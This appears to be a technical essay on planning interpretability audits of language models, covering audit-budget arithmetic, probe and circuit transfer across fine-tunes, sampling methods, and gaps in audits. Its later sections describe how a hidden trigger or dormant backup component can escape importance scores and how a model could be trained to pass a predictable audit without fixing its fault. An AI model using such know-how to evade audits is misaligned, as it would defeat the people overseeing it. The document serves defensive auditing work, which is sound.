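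Three independently pretrained models have the same design and training data. Each has 20 reproducible components, with close matches in the other two models, and 20 idiosyncratic ones. Explaining a component for the first time takes 10 hours, and confirming the explanation in another model takes 1.

A reproducible component therefore takes 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 hours for all three models, and all 20 take 240 hours. The idiosyncratic components take 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 hours, because the auditor has to start again in each model. The whole job would take 840 hours, but the auditor has 480.

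Suppose also that each idiosyncratic component is three times as important as a reproducible one, so it has a weight of 3 instead of 1. The components in the three models then have a total weight of 240.

| The auditor starts with | Reproducible components covered (of 60) | Idiosyncratic components covered (of 60) | Weight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic components | 0 | 48 | 48 × 3 = 144 |
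| Reproducible components | 60 | 24 | 60 + 24 × 3 = 132 |

Starting with the idiosyncratic components covers slightly more weight. The break-even point comes from comparing costs. Per model, a reproducible component takes 12/3 = 4 hours and an idiosyncratic one takes 10, so the two are equally good value when the idiosyncratic one has 10/4 = 2.5 times the weight. For $m$ models, with $a$ hours for a first explanation and $c$ for a confirmation, the break-even weight is

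$$w^* = \frac{a}{\big(a + (m-1)c\big)/m} = \frac{ma}{a + (m-1)c}$$

With one model, this falls to 1. Every component then takes 10 hours, so the auditor should start with the most important ones. With ten models, it rises to 5.3. It can never exceed the number of models, even if confirmation takes no time.

An existing catalogue changes the calculation for a single model. Suppose the auditor has already explained the reproducible components in a previous run and needs only an hour to confirm each one in the new model. The break-even weight is 10/1 = 10. With 200 hours, confirming the 20 known components and explaining 18 new ones covers a weight of 20 + 54 = 74, while spending all 200 hours on the 20 idiosyncratic components covers only 60. The auditor should confirm the known components first because they take much less time, even though they matter less.

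The weight of 3 is the least certain assumption. Bali and colleagues offer weak evidence that unstable heads matter more in some deeper layers, but their correlations don't give a ratio. Starting with the reproducible components would win by 108 to 96 if the true weight were 2, and by 84 to 48 if the weights were equal. An auditor of several runs who has no good estimate of the weights should therefore probably start with the components that recur across runs. An auditor examining a single model from scratch can ignore recurrence when setting priorities.

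### How cheap is confirmation?

For some tools, confirming an old finding in a new model does seem to take little effort. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer a refusal direction between 11 chat models from five families, testing all 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other.

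With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the carried direction had on average 54 per cent of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102 per cent. Random directions had at most 1 per cent of the effect, whether or not they were carried through the map.

The prompts used to fit the map have to activate whatever part of the model the tool reads. A map fitted only on school maths problems transferred 2 per cent of the refusal effect. In another test, Armstrong and colleagues transferred a direction that picks out correct answers to science questions. The map recovered only 16 per cent of the gain in accuracy, even though the ordinary fitting data included 600 questions from the same source. The tool reads a question followed by a candidate answer, but the fitting data contained only the questions. Adding prompts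 with answers raised the figure to 88 per cent.

These results concern directions, and no test for heads or neurons takes as little effort. Transferring the refusal direction also saves little, since anyone with the harmful and harmless prompts could estimate it from scratch in the new model. The transfer is more useful as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond.

### If the models are fine-tunes of one base

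If the three models are instead fine-tunes of one base, they may share components that are idiosyncratic compared with other pretraining runs, because each fine-tune inherits them. If every component survives fine-tuning, each takes 12 hours, and all 40 take 480 hours, the whole budget. Both kinds then take the same time, so the break-even weight is 1.

There is reasonable evidence that much does survive. As described earlier, models fine-tuned from the same base can share the attention heads behind a misaligned behaviour. Tsatsos (2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each: a chat model and one trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes'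 AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Tsatsos also reviews earlier results that mostly agree. In one, the same components tracked which object belonged to which person before and after fine-tuning. In another, directions that detected hidden triggers transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. An SAE fitted to the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version, but one fitted to the first-generation Gemma 2B reconstructed its chat model's activations poorly.

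Circuits seem to carry over less well than probes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found in a base model far outperformed random ones in its chat version, and vice versa, but that the smallest circuits didn't always transfer cleanly. The post-training method matters too, since it can change which components produce refusals.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging figures. The researchers identified the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to answer science questions, both before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning kept 52 per cent of the original circuit's heads, and the model that then also went through reinforcement learning kept 68 per cent. A head's importance was almost unrelated to how much its role changed, so an auditor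 couldn't assume that findings about the important heads were the safe ones to reuse.

However, the original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads, and the one after supervised fine-tuning had about 265. A random set of 265 heads would contain 46 per cent of the original circuit, so 52 per cent is barely better than chance. Either fine-tuning changed the circuit substantially or the search finds a different circuit each time. Repeating the search on the original model would help to show which.

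Partial survival still saves time. Suppose a share $s$ of components survives in each new fine-tune, and a component that fails its one-hour check takes another 10 hours to explain. The expected cost per component for three fine-tunes is

$$10 + 2\big(1 + 10(1-s)\big) = 32 - 20s \text{ hours}$$

The 40 components take 736 hours to audit if 68 per cent of them survive, and 864 hours if 52 per cent do. Starting again in every model would take 1,200 hours. On these assumptions, checking for survival first saves time whenever more than a tenth of the components survive.

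### Neyman allocation

Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a budget between groups. Jerzy Neyman published a version in 1934 that divides a sample according to each group's size and spread, and the cost-adjusted version also takes account of how much each observation costs. As SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives it, the share of the sample that goes to group $h$ is

$$\frac{n_h}{n} = \frac{N_h S_h / \sqrt{C_h}}{\sum_i N_i S_i / \sqrt{C_i}}$$

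where $N_h$ is the number of units in the group, $S_h$ is their standard deviation and $C_h$ is the cost of measuring one. For a given total cost, this division makes the estimate of the overall average as precise as possible.

Suppose an auditor has 240 hours to estimate how much ablating a component changes a model's refusal rate, on average across 400 components. Of these, 300 match components in an earlier model, so the auditor can reuse existing tests, which take one hour per component. The other 100 each need a new test, which takes four hours, and their effects vary more.

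| Group | Components | Standard deviation | Hours each | Size × spread ÷ √cost | Sample | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 300 | 2 points | 1 | 600 | 80 | 80 |
| Unmatched | 100 | 6 points | 4 | 300 | 40 | 160 |

Based on size and spread alone, the groups would get equal samples, because 300 × 2 = 100 × 6. Unmatched components take longer to audit, which cuts their share of the sample from a half to a third, though they still take two thirds of the hours. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, although it does here. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) gives methods that avoid rounding.

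Neyman allocation is designed to estimate an average, not to find one rare fault. Suppose a single unmatched component changes the refusal rate by 50 points and the others do almost nothing. The sample of 40 has a 40 per cent chance of including that component. The component contributes 50/400 = 0.125 points to the average, which is less than the estimate's standard error of about 0.23.

The auditor also has to estimate the standard deviations beforehand, usually from a small pilot sample. Ten pilot draws from the unmatched group would miss the faulty component 90 per cent of the time. The group would then look uniform, and the formula would assign it fewer draws. Neyman allocation is useful for questions such as how much refusal depends on unmatched components overall, but searching for a hidden trigger requires a different method.

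### An order of work

For one deployed model, a sensible audit starts with methods that can reveal unexpected problems, then reserves the most labor-intensive work for explaining what they find. The table divides 480 hours this way. The split is a judgement, since no study has compared different splits on the same models.

| Step | Hours | When to stop | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
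| Behavioural and probe screening | 180 | A fresh batch of 300 varied prompts reveals no new kind of problem | No prompt activates the trigger |
| Circuit search on flagged behaviours | 200 | Repeated searches return the same core, and it reproduces the behaviour on held-out prompts | One circuit mixes several mechanisms |
| Random sample of other components | 80 | The auditor has tested the number fixed in advance | The sample misses a rare fault |
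| Confirmation on fresh prompts | 20 | The auditor has run the number of trials fixed in advance | The fresh prompts share the old ones' flaws |

Screening comes first because an auditor needs to know which behaviour to look for before searching for its circuit, and because prompting tools found more of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench than other tools did. If a batch of 300 prompts reveals no new kind of problem, that suggests fewer than about 1 per cent of similar prompts would. This estimate doesn't apply to other sorts of prompt, so the auditor should vary the subject, format and language before ending the screening.

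Probes can broaden screening but need checking against simpler methods. On a second set of test prompts, Tsatsos's probes had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier using only the text scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of toxic requests, but also 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, this false-positive rate rose to 38–68 per cent. An auditor can therefore reuse a base model's probe on a fine-tune but should recalibrate the threshold.

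The 200 hours for circuit search are enough for 20 explanations at 10 hours each. Auditors can use gradient estimates, which take little compute, to choose where to look, then measure more carefully where the estimates seem unreliable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a check that flagged 7 to 19 per cent of components in three models. Applying a more compute-intensive correction to only the flagged components reduced the median error by 10 to 30 per cent.

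Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific to a task than circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, but Li and Subramani found them less consistent. If the search keeps returning different circuits, the auditor should report that the behaviour has no stable explanation yet and move on. If screening flags only a few behaviours, the auditor can spend the unused hours on the random sample.

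The random sample covers components that nothing has flagged. Quick tests suit it better than full explanations because they cover more components in the same time. If 80 one-hour ablation tests found no faults, and the test is reliable, an auditor could put the share of faulty components below about 4 per cent. The same 80 hours would allow only eight full explanations, and finding no faults in those would only put the share below 31 per cent.

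Sampling can also improve the estimates for components the auditor never measures. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that gradient estimates for a single prompt tend to err in the same direction. They spent part of a fixed budget on exact measurements of a random sample, stratified by the size of the estimates. They then added the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate and spent the rest of the budget checking the largest ones. On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with spending the whole budget on the largest estimates. This correction improves the typical estimate but won't reveal a single component with an unusually large error.

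With more compute, the auditor can put a limit on the largest effect that the search has missed. *AtP* (2024) proposes verifying the highest-ranked components, then patching many random subsets of components at once. For each component outside the top group, the auditor compares the average effect of subsets that include it, $\bar{d}_+$, with that of subsets that don't, $\bar{d}_-$. The upper limit on its own effect is

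$$\theta = |\bar{d}_+ - \bar{d}_-| + t \cdot s$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference and $t$ sets the confidence level. If the averages are 5.2 and 5.0 and the standard error is 0.1, the 95 per cent limit is about 0.2 + 1.64 × 0.1 = 0.36. The highest such limit applies to all the unverified components, and the auditor can stop once it falls below the smallest effect that would matter.

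The method assumes that effects roughly add up, but they don't when one component can back up another. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, and each removed subset includes any given component with probability 0.1. Only a tenth of the subsets that remove the first head also remove the second, so the first head's measured effect is a tenth of the damage from removing both. The limit could therefore look reassuring even if removing both heads would eliminate the behaviour.

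The auditor can use the last 20 hours to spend one hour confirming each explanation on prompts that were not used to find it. The auditor should write down the prediction and the pass mark before testing, because a pass mark chosen afterwards is easy to meet. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different edges can do the same job, so the test should check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour, not whether a new search returns the same edges. New prompts from the old template are a poor test, because a circuit or probe that depends on the template will still pass.

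If the claim is about a training recipe or a tool, the auditor also has to repeat the confirmation in other pretraining runs, as Biderman and colleagues recommend. If the claim is about one model, it is better to use those hours to test more varied prompts.

### Dangerous components with low importance scores

Importance scores guide much of this plan, but a dangerous component can have a score of zero. Gong and colleagues proved that this problem can be unavoidable by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects while the main components are working. No score based only on those measurements of single components can distinguish them, however much compute the auditor uses.

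Ablating the main components and scoring the rest again can reveal the difference, and it takes little compute. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, it requires two model runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per batch of prompts. The auditor should do this for every circuit the search finds. But it works only if the auditor ablates the right components. When Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the ranking of backups was no better than chance.

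Rescoring therefore helps with behaviours the auditor has already found. It won't expose a component that responds only to an unknown trigger, and neither will the random sample if its ablation tests use ordinary prompts. More varied screening is the best protection available, so it gets 180 hours here. The audit report should state clearly that such a component could still go undetected.

### Gaps in a predictable plan

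A fixed plan also lets the developer learn which components the auditor won't examine. If the auditor always examines the same 60 of 600 components, a developer who knows the list could train a model to pass the audit without fixing the fault. This can also happen unintentionally, when a developer repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes the same tests.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends setting priorities by the company's risk profile instead of rotating through every unit. That is a good use of limited hours, but anyone who knows the risk profile can still predict which areas will get little attention.

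Financial auditors face the same difficulty. Under PCAOB's *AS 2301*, they should make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable from year to year. An auditor of AI models could publish the sampling method but draw the random sample only after the developer has handed over the final weights. If the auditor drew 60 of 600 components, each would have a 10 per cent chance of being included, even if the developer knew how the draw worked. Publishing the sampling seed afterwards would let others check that the auditor hadn't picked convenient components.

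The auditor should also keep some screening prompts secret and replace them after each audit. Part of the prompt set should stay the same, because otherwise it would be hard to tell whether a new model was safer than the last or had faced an easier audit.
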